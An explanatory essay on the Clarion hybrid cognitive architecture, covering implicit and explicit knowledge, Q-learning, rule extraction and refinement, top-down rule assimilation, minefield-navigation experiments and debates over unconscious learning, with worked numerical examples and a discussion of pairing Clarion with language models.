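# Top-down and bottom-up learning in hybrid cognitive architectures, and whether language models can learn continuously

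## Implicit and explicit knowledge in a two-level model of the mind

A cognitive architecture is a computational model of the fixed structure of a mind, within which researchers can simulate many different tasks. In *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, Sun, Helie and Wilson compare it to a building's architecture, whose overall design and main divisions stay the same whatever happens inside. Some architectures use only symbols, for instance in rules such as "if the light is red, stop". A hybrid architecture adds a neural network, which learns from experience and stores what it has learned as numbers. Clarion is a hybrid architecture that Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, has developed with collaborators since the 1990s. Its full name is Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction On-line, where "connectionist" is an older term for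 "based on neural networks".

Clarion can learn in two directions. In bottom-up learning, the network acquires a skill by trial and error, and the architecture then forms rules from it. In top-down learning, the architecture starts with a rule, and practice changes the network until it can perform the skill without the rule. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, proposed replacing Clarion's small networks with language models. He expects the combination to learn continuously and in real time from the situations it meets. Most of the difficulty is that language models in ordinary use do not learn this way.

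### Knowing how to type

Implicit knowledge shows in performance, but its holder cannot readily state it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can state, inspect and apply as a rule. Psychologists at Vanderbilt and Kobe universities gave 100 people a short typing test, then gave them 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) reports that, on average, they typed 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy but could correctly place only 15 of the 26 letters. They had some explicit knowledge of the keyboard, but less than their typing required, and most skills similarly mix the two kinds of knowledge.

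The same team then had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the keys differently. Afterwards, the typists placed only 17 letters. The usual theory of automatic skill predicts that people who have just learned a layout should remember it, because learners start by attending to every step and lose awareness of the steps with repetition. The researchers concluded that typists never memorise the key positions. Gordon Logan, who supervised the work, recalled, however, that typing classes in his boyhood began by making pupils memorise the keyboard.

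Writers often conflate the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge with the one between procedural and declarative knowledge. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, and declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts. In the standard scheme, which *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* sets out, declarative memory is the same as explicit memory, and habits and skills are implicit. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, still accepted this as a rough match. Clarion, however, keeps the two distinctions separate, and typing involves all four combinations. The rule "hold down Shift for a capital" is procedural and explicit, while knowing how to move a finger to the K is procedural and implicit. Knowing that Q is at the top left is declarative, and it is explicit if the typist can state it. A feeling that a word on the screen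 is misspelt, without knowing why, is declarative and implicit.

Sotala's *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)* credits the psychologist Keith Stanovich with coining the familiar terms "System 1" and "System 2", and Daniel Kahneman with popularizing them. On one definition, System 2 covers the processes that need working memory, the small store that holds what a person is attending to. Kahneman emphasizes speed, describing System 1 as fast and automatic and System 2 as slow and deliberate. Sun often uses the terms as loose synonyms for implicit and explicit, but his *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models* objects to the assumptions that come with them. Intuition can be slow, as when the solution to a problem surfaces long after a person has put the problem aside. People can also steer intuition consciously to some extent. Sun's simulations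 led him to think that implicit processes are generally faster for action, but generally not for facts and reasoning. Speed is therefore a poor test of whether knowledge is implicit, and a better test is whether the person who has it can state it.

### The parts of Clarion

*Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) describes four subsystems. The action-centered subsystem holds procedural knowledge and chooses what to do. The non-action-centered subsystem holds declarative knowledge, including memories of particular events, and reasons with it, usually at the command of the action-centered subsystem. The motivational subsystem contains drives, such as hunger or a desire for social approval, and the goals that arise from them. The metacognitive subsystem regulates the others, for instance by selecting a goal or setting what counts as a reward.

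Every subsystem has a top level for explicit knowledge and a bottom level for implicit knowledge. The top level contains "chunks", single nodes that each stand for a concept. In *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, Wilson, Helie and Sun give the example of a table, which Clarion defines by its features and their values: size large, colour white, number of legs four. A rule connects a condition chunk to an action chunk. Anyone who opens the program can read what a rule prescribes, and the architecture can check, edit or delete the rule as a unit.

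In the original Clarion, the bottom level is a small neural network. Some of its nodes stand for features and their values, so the chunk for "table" has links down to the nodes for "large", "white" and "four legs". A layer of nodes with no individual meaning sits between these input nodes and the output nodes, which stand for actions. The network's knowledge is spread across all its connections. Slusarz and Sun chose networks because a store that works, but whose elements have no readable labels, is a fair imitation of knowledge that people can use but cannot state.

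Sun supposes that the two levels overlap a good deal, so that an agent may hold much the same knowledge in both forms, and that they perform better together than either would alone. His group has tested the design mainly by simulating published experiments. The tutorial by Sun and colleagues lists about twenty, including experiments on artificial grammars, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and the control of an imaginary factory. In his 2025 paper, Sun writes that Clarion accounts for a wider range of psychological findings than other architectures do. But *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) ranks Clarion behind ACT-R, an older and more widely used architecture, in the number of human behaviours simulated. Even a good fit would be limited evidence, because a model with this many adjustable parts can fit a lot of data without being right.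 Slusarz and Sun partly address this problem by fixing most of their parameters in advance, based on earlier work, instead of adjusting them to match the human results.

### How the bottom level learns

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights hold everything the network has learned. Before training they are small random numbers (between −0.01 and 0.01 in Slusarz and Sun's simulations), so the outputs are useless. The difference between an output and its target is called the error. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the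 outputs come close to their targets.

This requires a target, and often nobody can supply one. In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998), people steered a simulated submarine through a minefield using gauges that showed fuel, the range and bearing of the destination, and sonar readings in seven directions. No teacher could have listed the correct turn for every combination of readings. Learners instead got a result, mostly at the end, when the submarine reached its destination or blew up.

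Clarion's bottom level copes with this by reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward, and in particular by Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-value is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each action the estimate changes as follows:

Q(x,a) := Q(x,a) + α[r + γ max Q(y,b) − Q(x,a)]

Here x is the agent's state when it acted, such as the gauge readings, and a is the action it took. The immediate reward is r, and y is the new state. The term max Q(y,b) is the highest value among the actions b available in y. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The sign := means that the quantity on the right replaces the old value on the left.

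Suppose turning left has a Q-value of 0.50, the turn brings no immediate reward, and the best action in the new position has a Q-value of 0.80. With γ at 0.9, the turn now appears to be worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is 0.22 more than the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the new Q-value is 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

The estimate has improved even though the submarine has received no reward, because the update used a later estimate in place of the missing result. Over many runs, these updates spread the value of reaching the destination backwards, first to the last turn before it, then to the turn before that. Where every action gets its reward immediately, as in the factory simulations, the term with γ drops out and the Q-value moves towards r.

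In Clarion, the network computes Q-values instead of looking them up in a table, with one output for each action. The error is the bracketed difference (0.22 in the example) for the action taken and zero for the others. Under the formula that Wilson and colleagues give, with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that carries an input of 1 into an output unit whose value is 0.5 changes by 0.1 × 1 × 0.22 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.0055. Each weight changes by a small amount like this, so the output moves toward 0.72 but is not exactly 0.522 afterward.

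The same weights also help determine the value of every other state, so what the submarine learns in one spot carries over to others. This helps when the spots are alike, but when they differ it can damage what the network learned before. In bad cases, the result is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new.

### One decision, from start to finish

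Sun, Merrill and Peterson set out the working of the action-centered subsystem as a cycle, which the program repeats at every step of a task:

1. Observe the current state x.
2. Compute, at the bottom level, the Q-value of every possible action in x.
3. Find the rules at the top level whose conditions match x, and the actions they prescribe.
4. Combine the results from both levels and choose an action.
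5. Perform the action, and observe the new state y and any reward r.
6. Update the bottom level by Q-learning and the top level by adding, revising or deleting rules. Then begin again.

In the last step, the network changes gradually, while a rule appears, changes or disappears all at once. The architecture may have gathered statistics on the rule for some time beforehand.

For the fourth step the simplest method is a weighted sum. If l(a) is 1 when a rule prescribes action a and 0 when none does, and q(a) is the Q-value of a, then the combined value is

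v(a) = w₁ × l(a) + w₂ × q(a)

where w₁ and w₂ say how much the top level and the bottom level count. (They are settings of the architecture and have nothing to do with the weights inside the network.) Clarion then draws an action at random, with odds that favour high values. The rule for the draw is the Boltzmann distribution, which for two actions a and b reads

p(a) = exp(v(a)/τ) / [exp(v(a)/τ) + exp(v(b)/τ)]

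In this formula, p(a) is the probability of choosing a, exp is the exponential function, and τ (tau), the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. At a high temperature the choice is close to a coin toss, while near zero the agent nearly always chooses the action with the higher value. Some randomness is useful because an agent that always took the action it rated highest would never discover that it had underrated another.

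Slusarz and Sun set w₁ to 0.2, w₂ to 0.8 and τ to 0.01. Suppose the submarine uses these settings, and the network assigns a value of 0.50 to a left turn and 0.74 to a right turn, while the one rule that matches the gauge readings prescribes a left turn.

| | Rule, l | Q-value, q | Combined value, v | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.600 | 0.69 |
| Right | 0 | 0.74 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592 | 0.31 |

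The formula divides the gap of 0.008 by the temperature of 0.01, which gives 0.8, so the probability of a left turn is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Without the rule, the combined values would have been 0.400 for left and 0.592 for right, and the submarine would have turned left about five times in a billion. With the rule and a temperature of 0.1, the probability of a left turn would be 0.52. At these settings, the submarine usually follows the rule unless the network's Q-value for the right turn is more than 0.25 higher than for the left.

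Clarion can also combine the levels in other ways. In the version that Wilson and colleagues teach, each level can pick its own action, and Clarion then selects one level at random, with probabilities based on how often each has succeeded. A rule can also veto an action.

### Weights and context in a language model

A language model is also a neural network, but one with billions of weights. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The text itself supplies the correct answers, and backpropagation adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. The developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. Once the model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed. Producing an answer only requires running the network from input to output. Learning from the exchange would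 also require an error signal, which ordinary conversation seldom provides in a clean form, and a backward pass, which takes a lot of computation. One set of weights also usually serves many people, so a change made because of one user would reach all of them and might spoil something the developer had tested before release.

The context, which is the text the model reads when it produces an answer, does change from one moment to the next. It includes the user's question, the conversation so far and any instructions or documents that the user or developer has added. If a user tells a model that the office has moved to Mill Street, it will give the right address for the rest of the conversation, but not in a new conversation without that sentence. Some products appear to remember their users, but they commonly do so by saving notes as text and putting them back into the context later. Context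 has the advantage of taking effect immediately, and anyone can read or correct it. Sun similarly argues that guiding a model through explicit knowledge takes less time than tuning it repeatedly, and adapts to a new situation at once.

### Activation and learning

Clarion distinguishes activation from learning. Activation is the influence of one level on the other during a decision, and it leaves the weights and rules unchanged. In top-down activation, a chunk at the top level activates the nodes for its features at the bottom level, while in bottom-up activation the features activate the chunk. Learning is a lasting change to the rules or weights. Bottom-up learning adds or alters a rule, and top-down learning alters the weights.

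A single turn of the submarine can involve both activation and learning. The rule tips the choice toward a left turn, which is activation. After the submarine turns, the bottom level receives its error and its weights change, which is learning. If the rule is a good one, repeating this sequence raises the Q-value of the left turn until the network would choose it without the rule, which is one way assimilation can begin.

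In Sun's proposal for language models, a prompt replaces top-down activation, and the model's output, in a form the top level can use, replaces bottom-up activation. A rule in the prompt can therefore change an answer completely without changing the network's weights, however often the rule is repeated. The weights change only if another process updates them.

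## Bottom-up learning: extracting rules from practised behaviour

In bottom-up learning, a learner first acquires a skill and then extracts explicit rules from it. When Sun's group began work on Clarion, most models that separated implicit from explicit knowledge used the reverse order, in which a learner starts with facts and instructions and turns them into fluent performance through practice. Sun and colleagues objected in 1998 that people can learn some complex skills without much prior explicit knowledge. They cited one experiment in which explicit knowledge grew alongside the skill but lagged behind it.

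They also pointed to a parallel in child development. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed in 1986 that a child's low-level implicit representations become more abstract, more explicit and easier for the child to access during development. She called this "representational redescription". Clarion applies the same shift from implicit to explicit to the learning of a single task, and defines each step as a calculation.

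### Three sources of rules

Clarion's algorithm for bottom-up learning is rule extraction and refinement, or RER. When an action chosen by the bottom level turns out well, RER records the situation and the action as a rule, then widens or narrows the rule based on later experience.

Clarion can also find rules without the bottom level's help. In what Wilson and colleagues call independent rule learning, the top level generates rules at random or in an order that suits the task, tries them out and deletes those that do badly. A simulated submarine might try the rule "if a mine is close ahead, turn right" before its network has learned anything about mines. This learning is not fully independent, because Clarion may still use the network's Q-values to judge whether a rule worked.

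A designer builds in fixed rules, the agent brings them from earlier experience, or someone else supplies them. None of them come from practice at the task, and top-down learning starts from them.

RER extracts rules without examining the network's weights, whereas some other methods wait until training has ended and then work out rules from the strengths of the connections. RER uses only the state, the action, the result and the Q-values that the network outputs, so it can run from the first step of training, while the network is still changing. An extracted rule is therefore a record of what worked, which may differ from what the network has learned. The two levels can then disagree, as they did when a rule favoured a left turn and the Q-values favoured a right turn.

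### How RER forms and revises a rule

The algorithm runs after every action and begins by testing whether the action succeeded. Most steps through a minefield bring no reward, so the test has to rely on Q-values. Sun and colleagues construct a rule only if

r + γ max Q(y,b) − Q(x,a) > threshold

The left side is the same error that trains the network, so an action counts as a success if it turns out sufficiently better than its Q-value indicated. In the earlier example, a left turn had a Q-value of 0.50, but the position it led to implied a value of 0.72, so the error was 0.22. With a threshold of 0.1, the turn would count as a success.

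But the error shrinks towards zero as the network learns, so a good action that the network has fully learned would no longer pass. To judge existing rules, the 1998 paper leaves out the discount factor γ and uses max Q(y,b) − Q(x,a) + r. Once the Q-value of the left turn has settled at 0.72, this comes to 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08, so the turn still counts as a success if the threshold is below 0.08. *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks* (Sun, Peterson and Merrill, 1996) describes an earlier version of the algorithm that used three tests in successive phases of training. It checked first the immediate reward, then the error, and finally whether the action's Q-value was close to the highest one available in that state. In tasks that reward every action immediately, Clarion can just check whether r exceeds a threshold.

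RER constructs a new rule when an action succeeds and no existing rule covers the step. The rule's condition copies the current state exactly. For the submarine, the condition would list the fuel, the range, the bearing and all seven sonar readings, and the rule would prescribe a left turn whenever those exact values recurred. At this stage the rule is so specific that it will seldom apply again.

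Clarion then counts each rule's successes (positive matches, PM) and failures (negative matches, NM) when the state matches the rule's condition and the prescribed action follows. It keeps the same counts for every variation of the condition that adds or removes a single value on a single gauge, so it has evidence about a change before making it. In the version that Wilson and colleagues teach, the program multiplies all the counts by 0.9 at the end of each episode (one run from start to finish), so recent results weigh more. A success from five episodes ago counts for only 0.59.

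To compare two conditions, A and B, that lead to the same action, Clarion uses a measure called information gain:

IG(A,B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1)/(PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1)/(PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

Each fraction is a success rate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. A rule that has succeeded in its only trial therefore scores 2/3 instead of 100 per cent, and an untried rule scores 1/2. Because of the logarithms, the measure depends on the ratio of the two rates. A gain of 0 means the rates are equal, and a gain of 1 means A's rate is twice B's.

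Suppose the left-turn rule has had 8 successes and 2 failures, which gives a score of 9/12, or 0.75. The baseline is a "match-all" rule, which prescribes a left turn in every state. If left turns in general have had 20 successes and 30 failures, the match-all rule scores 21/52, or 0.404. The information gain is log₂(0.75/0.404), or about 0.89, so turning left when the rule's condition is met works much better than turning left in general.

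**Expansion.** If a rule's gain over the match-all rule exceeds a threshold, and a wider condition would do better still, Clarion adopts the wider condition. Say the rule applies when the target is slightly to the left and there is no mine on that side. Two of the possible expansions might have these records:

| Condition for turning left | Successes | Failures | Score | Gain over current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
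| Target slightly left, no mine on the left (current rule) | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Target slightly or far left, no mine on the left | 13 | 2 | 14/17 = 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Target slightly left, no mine or a distant mine on the left | 9 | 7 | 10/18 = 0.56 | −0.43 |

Clarion would add "far left" to the bearings the rule accepts, and the rule would still exclude distant mines. Clarion then resets the rule's counts to zero and deactivates any narrower rules that the new one covers, keeping them on a list in case it needs them again.

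**Shrinking and deletion.** Clarion removes a value from a rule's condition when the rule does poorly against the match-all rule and the narrower condition has a better record. If the expanded rule went on to have 3 successes and 9 failures, its score would be 4/14, and its gain over the match-all rule would be about −0.50. If all 3 successes but only 2 of the failures had come with the target slightly left, the old condition would score 4/7, twice as high, which is a gain of 1 over the expanded rule. Clarion would then remove "far left" again and reactivate any rules on the list that the shrunken rule no longer covers. If shrinking leaves a gauge with no accepted values, the rule cannot match anything and Clarion deletes it. The formula gives a condition that never matches a score of 1/2, so a rule with one value left on every gauge is at risk of deletion once its own score falls below 1/2.

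Wilson and colleagues show the same process in a task where an X appears in one of four positions, in an order that repeats, and people gradually learn to anticipate the next position. If the order is 1 2 3 2 3 4, the first rule for the last position is

1 2 3 2 3 → 4

Expansion can turn this into

\* 2 3 2 3 → 4

and then into

\* 2 \* 2 3 → 4

where an asterisk means that any position will do. The rule now requires three facts about the past instead of five and still gives the right answer every time. It cannot lose the first 2 as well. The rule \* \* \* 2 3 → 4 would also match 3 4 1 2 3, which the next 2 follows, so it would be wrong half the time. Its score would fall to about half that of the narrower rule, and RER would reject the change.

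### What extracted rules add to the network

The 1996 paper compared Clarion with a network that learned by Q-learning alone. The agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, and could sense only what was immediately to its left, in front and to its right. Q-learning alone needed about 15,300 moves to complete its first 60 episodes. Versions of Clarion that also extracted rules needed between about 4,600 and 6,500, and ended with an average of six to nine rules. After training, the network alone took 149 steps to reach the goal. The versions of Clarion took between 11 and 54, and each did better with both levels than with either alone.

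When the researchers moved the trained agents to a larger maze, the rules alone often did better than the two levels together. In one version, the rules took 234 steps, the two levels together took 492, and the bottom-level network alone took 1,290. The network's knowledge was apparently more closely tied to the first maze than the rules were. In an easy minefield with only 10 mines, Q-learning succeeded in 38 of 500 training episodes, while the versions with rules succeeded in 254 to 302.

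These results support extracting rules more strongly than refining them. In the maze, versions that expanded and shrank their rules learned no faster than versions that kept each rule as first recorded. In the minefield, refinement led to more successes at one setting of the rules' weight and fewer at another. Much of the benefit seems to come from storing a successful step immediately, whereas the network would need many repetitions to learn it.

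### People in the minefield

To find out whether people learn in a similar way, Sun and colleagues had them steer the simulated submarine through 60 mines. The layout changed in every episode. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, and it succeeded if the submarine reached its target and failed if it hit a mine or ran out of fuel. Participants in the standard condition completed 100 episodes a day for five days. The researchers assumed that the time limit would force people to react from moment to moment and so learn bottom-up.

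Other conditions were designed to strengthen or weaken explicit thinking. One group stepped through replays of some of their episodes on the first, third and fifth days and said what they had been thinking, while a comparison group did so only on the fifth. A third group talked through 15 of the 25 episodes in a single session. In the dual-task condition, people steered while listening to a stream of words, about one every three seconds, and called out whenever a word belonged to a given category. Two more groups practised with 30 mines, one with the word task and one without, until they succeeded 80 per cent of the time, then moved to 60 mines with no second task.

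Moderate verbalisation improved performance, while the second task worsened it both during training and after the move to the harder minefield. Heavy verbalisers succeeded in only 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 33 per cent for moderate verbalisers. Without one heavy verbaliser who reached 60 per cent, the 10 per cent figure falls to about 3. The comparison is imperfect because the heavy verbalisers had only 25 episodes of practice, and the paper does not report how much the moderate verbalisers had.

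For each experiment, the researchers compared 10 people with 10 runs of the model. Clarion showed the same effects as the people, and its learning curves in the standard, verbalisation and dual-task conditions correlated with the human curves at between .82 and .91, where 1 is a perfect linear match. However, high correlations are easy to obtain here because learning curves usually rise quickly and then level off, and any two curves of that shape will correlate well even if different processes produced them.

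### How much the match explains

A larger problem is that Sun and colleagues changed the model to represent each condition. They adjusted the thresholds for learning rules, which control how readily the top level acquires knowledge:

| Condition | Effect on people | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate verbalisation | Better performance | Lower rule-learning thresholds, and replay of stored episodes |
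| Heavy verbalisation | Much worse performance | Still lower thresholds |
| Second task | Worse performance | Much higher thresholds |

The changes have a rationale, since talking about a task plausibly encourages people to form rules, and a second task plausibly leaves them less attention for the first. But lowering the thresholds could make the model perform better or worse, depending on how far the researchers lowered them, and they had no independent measurement for choosing the amount. The simulation therefore shows that Clarion can reproduce the pattern, which is weaker evidence than if Clarion had predicted it.

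In an earlier report on the same research, *A Summary of Skill Learning Using A Bottom-Up Model*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1997) attributed much of the benefit of verbalisation to rehearsal. They represented rehearsal by replaying episodes, did not mention lower thresholds, and got a correlation of .84. A year later they attributed most of the benefit to extra rule learning, and the fit was about as good. The learning curves evidently cannot show whether talking helped people to form rules or only to rehearse what they had done. The 1998 paper concedes that there is no way to verify the contribution of each level directly.

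The model's assumption that distraction by a second task suppresses the top level is also open to question. In *Declarative Strategies Persist Under Increased Cognitive Load*, Crossley, Paul and colleagues (2016) concluded that people can keep using explicit strategies when they have more to do at once. If so, a second task may make explicit thinking slower or less accurate without shifting control to the implicit level.

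Studying individual learners closely would give better evidence on which kind of knowledge comes first. Gordon and Subramanian did this with the same simulator in *A Cognitive Model of Learning to Navigate*, recording what seven people said as they steered through 25 slowly drifting mines. All of them divided the task into avoiding mines and heading for the target. They usually watched the sonar when mines were near and the bearing otherwise, and some became proficient after only a few episodes. A reinforcement learner that started with no knowledge never got above a 3 per cent success rate, even in training runs of more than 10,000 episodes, because the only reward came at the end of as many as 200 steps.

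People probably did so much better because they already knew how to get around obstacles, and some of that knowledge was explicit enough to describe. Many participants in Sun's laboratory likewise ranked the sonar as the most important gauge and the bearing as the second. A model that starts with random network weights and no rules therefore lacks knowledge that people bring to the task.

In a later experiment with 60 mines, Gordon, Subramanian and colleagues tracked the eye movements of five students and occasionally asked them what they were learning (*Modeling Individual Differences in Learning a Navigation Task*, 1998). Three became experts, and the paper follows two of them in detail. At about episode 45, one said that "only the middle sonar can kill me", and at the same time her gaze narrowed to the sonar and the bearing. By episode 67 she said the idea was confirmed, and she began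 to slow down near mines and sweep from side to side looking for a gap. She stated her hypothesis before acting on it, which is closer to independent rule learning than to RER.

The other student began to scan the sonar, seemingly with purpose, at episode 85. At episode 122 his gaze settled on the same two gauges, and he said tentatively that it helped to see neighbouring circles on the sonar as a single "stone". He started to steer faster and straighter, but did not state the idea with confidence until episode 136. This looks more like bottom-up learning, although he could already say something about the idea when his steering changed. Two people are too few to show which order is more common, but they show that both can occur in the task Sun used to argue for bottom-up learning.

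### Whether the first knowledge is unconscious

Sun's case for bottom-up learning draws on experiments that seem to show people learning things they are unaware of. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed such experiments and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They argued that an experiment must meet two conditions to do so. Under their Information Criterion, the researcher must ask about the knowledge that actually improved the person's performance. Under their Sensitivity Criterion, the test of awareness must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

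In a 1987 study, a target appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen. Its positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials of each sequence determined its position on the seventh. Over 4,608 sequences, people became faster at finding the seventh target, yet nobody could report any of the rules. But the researchers counted people as aware only if they could give a complete sequence of positions. Knowing just the sixth position was useful, because after a target in a given quarter, the next was twice as likely to appear in two of the quarters as in the other two. Someone who consciously noticed this would have become faster and still been counted as unaware. The researchers also interviewed people without the screen, keys and rhythm of the task, all of which might have helped them remember.

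The same objection applies to artificial grammar experiments, the best-known evidence for implicit learning. People memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. In the original 1967 experiment, participants were right 79 per cent of the time but could not state the rules. Shanks and St. John replied that participants may not have learned any rules and may instead have remembered whole strings and common pairs of letters, which people can often report when asked. They thought some conditioning experiments tested awareness better, and in those, people who did not notice that a picture predicted an electric shock showed no sign of having learned to expect one.

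Twenty years later, Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, extended the argument to decisions and again found "little convincing evidence" of unconscious influence. They asked for tests of awareness that are reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. One of their examples is an experiment in which shoppers tended to choose the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings and explained the choice by the quality of the stockings. This is usually taken to show that position influenced them without their knowing. But the shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it was no worse than the last. They would then end up with the right-most pair, and their explanation would be true.

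Several researchers accepted the criticism of the tests but rejected the general conclusion. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but denied that this rules out every kind of unconscious influence. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcomed the advice on method but thought scepticism about unconscious processes was unwarranted. The critics kept their position in their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*.

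The older definition of implicit learning and the experiments built on it depend on showing that awareness is absent, but a better test might always find some. Reber (2013) describes how to avoid this problem by defining the memory systems by parts of the brain. Declarative memory is then whatever the memory system of the medial temporal lobe (a region that includes the hippocampus) does, and all other memory is nondeclarative. This definition is precise, but Reber notes that it gives no direct insight into how the two kinds of memory operate, which a model such as Clarion has to specify.

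Clarion's bottom level requires only knowledge that shows in performance and that people cannot readily state; the knowledge need not be unconscious. Shanks and St. John accept that there have been many satisfactory demonstrations of such knowledge, but they dispute the inference that it belongs to a second system. They argue that people have one body of conscious knowledge, and that a task with plenty of cues brings out more of it than an interview does. If they are right, someone who becomes able to explain a skill has become better at retrieving knowledge they already had, whereas Clarion copies knowledge from one store to another.

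Shanks and St. John accept a different division, between slowly testing hypotheses about rules and quickly memorising instances and fragments. RER combines elements of both. It records a single instance as a rule, then generalises that rule only as far as its counts of success and failure justify.

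## Top-down learning: how reinforcement learning absorbs a rule

In top-down learning, a learner starts with explicit knowledge, such as an instruction, and builds implicit knowledge from it. Sun (2012), in *Bottom-Up Learning and Top-Down Learning*, describes the second step as "assimilating explicit knowledge into an implicit form". Assimilation is complete when the bottom, implicit level can do what the rule prescribed without using the rule. For example, a new typist who has just read "hold down Shift for a capital" recalls the instruction at each capital, but after enough practice presses Shift without recalling it.

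Clarion's top-down learning starts from fixed rules, which do not come from practice at the task. According to Sun's *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures*, Clarion can combine a new rule with others at the top level, where the rule takes effect immediately, and it can assimilate the rule into the bottom level. The rule can stay at the top level after assimilation, so the agent can end up with the same knowledge in both forms.

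The second copy is useful because explicit reasoning is slow. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes Clarion's arrangement as a solution to a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. A rule is quick to change, but the agent has to find and apply it at every step. A practised routine takes little computation to run, though changing it takes longer.

### Guided practice and direct imitation

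The bottom level can learn a rule in two ways. In guided practice, the agent follows the rule, and the bottom level learns from the resulting rewards. In direct imitation, backpropagation trains the bottom level using the rule's output as the correct answer.

Guided practice is reinforcement learning, while imitation is supervised learning, or learning from examples with correct answers. Clarion's bottom level can learn both ways. Slusarz and Sun reserve supervised learning for tasks where someone can determine a single correct output for each input, which nobody could do for the minefield. But a rule that prescribes one action gives a single target output for every state it covers, even if the action is a bad one.

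In the formulas that Wilson and colleagues give, the two routes train the network on different errors. When rewards are immediate, the error in guided practice is r − Q(x,a) for the action the agent performed and zero for all the others. In imitation, the error is target − Q(x,a) for every action, and the target can be 1 for the action the rule prescribes and 0 for the rest. Imitation does not use the reward r, and the agent need not act, since a program could run through a list of states, look up what the rule prescribes in each, and train the network on the answers.

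Sun's group does not give the routes separate names. Wilson and colleagues write that fixed rules "act in a supervisory capacity" to guide the bottom level, which could describe either route.

### Learning from actions that a rule chose

Guided practice is possible because Q-learning can learn from an action no matter how the agent chose it. The bottom level updates a Q-value from the state, the action, the reward and the new state, whether the action came from a rule, a human teacher or a coin toss.

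Q-learning also calculates an action's value from the highest Q-value available in the next position, regardless of what chooses the next action. In the earlier submarine example, the best action in the new position had a Q-value of 0.80, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the turn appeared to be worth 0.72. Suppose a rule then chooses a different action, with a Q-value of 0.30. Q-learning still uses 0.80, while a related method called SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next and would value the turn at 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.27. SARSA estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does now, including following the rule. If the rule is going to disappear, Q-learning's estimate is more useful because it reflects how well the agent could do by choosing the best action it knows from then on.

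The bottom level can learn only so much this way. The mathematical guarantee that Q-values become correct applies to values in a table, not to a neural network, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent that always obeys a rule visits only the states the rule leads to and tries only one action in each. For example, if a rule keeps the submarine well away from mines, the network gets no training in escaping them.

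Imitation can suffer from the same problem. Engineers found that controllers trained on recordings of skilled human operators were brittle, and a program that copies only an expert's smooth runs has little information about what to do after a mistake. A rule has an advantage over a recording because a program can apply it in any state that meets its condition, including states that a skilled agent would rarely enter.

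### A true rule

Suppose an agent faces a machine with four buttons. Pressing green brings a reward of 1, and pressing red, blue or yellow brings nothing. The agent keeps a table with a Q-value for each button. All the Q-values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent's rule is "press green".

In guided practice, the rule makes the agent press green every time. After the first press, the value of green rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second press raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.875. The other values stay at 0. If the designer now removes the rule and sets the temperature to 0.2, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that the agent presses green by itself:

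exp(0.875/0.2) / [exp(0.875/0.2) + 3 × exp(0/0.2)] = 79.4/82.4 = 0.96

| Guided trials | Q-value of green | Probability of green without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 96% |

Without a rule, the agent would press at random until it hit green, which would take four trials on average. It would need a little over six trials on average to collect three rewarded presses, compared with three trials when it follows the rule.

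The saving is much larger when a reward comes only after a long sequence. If the agent had to press ten correct buttons in a row to get anything, random pressing would succeed about once in a million attempts. An agent with the right rules would succeed at the first attempt, though it would still need about ten successful runs before the first button had any value, because each run passes the value back only one step. The reinforcement learner that never got above 3 per cent in Gordon and Subramanian's minefield was in this situation, and a few good rules might have helped it considerably.

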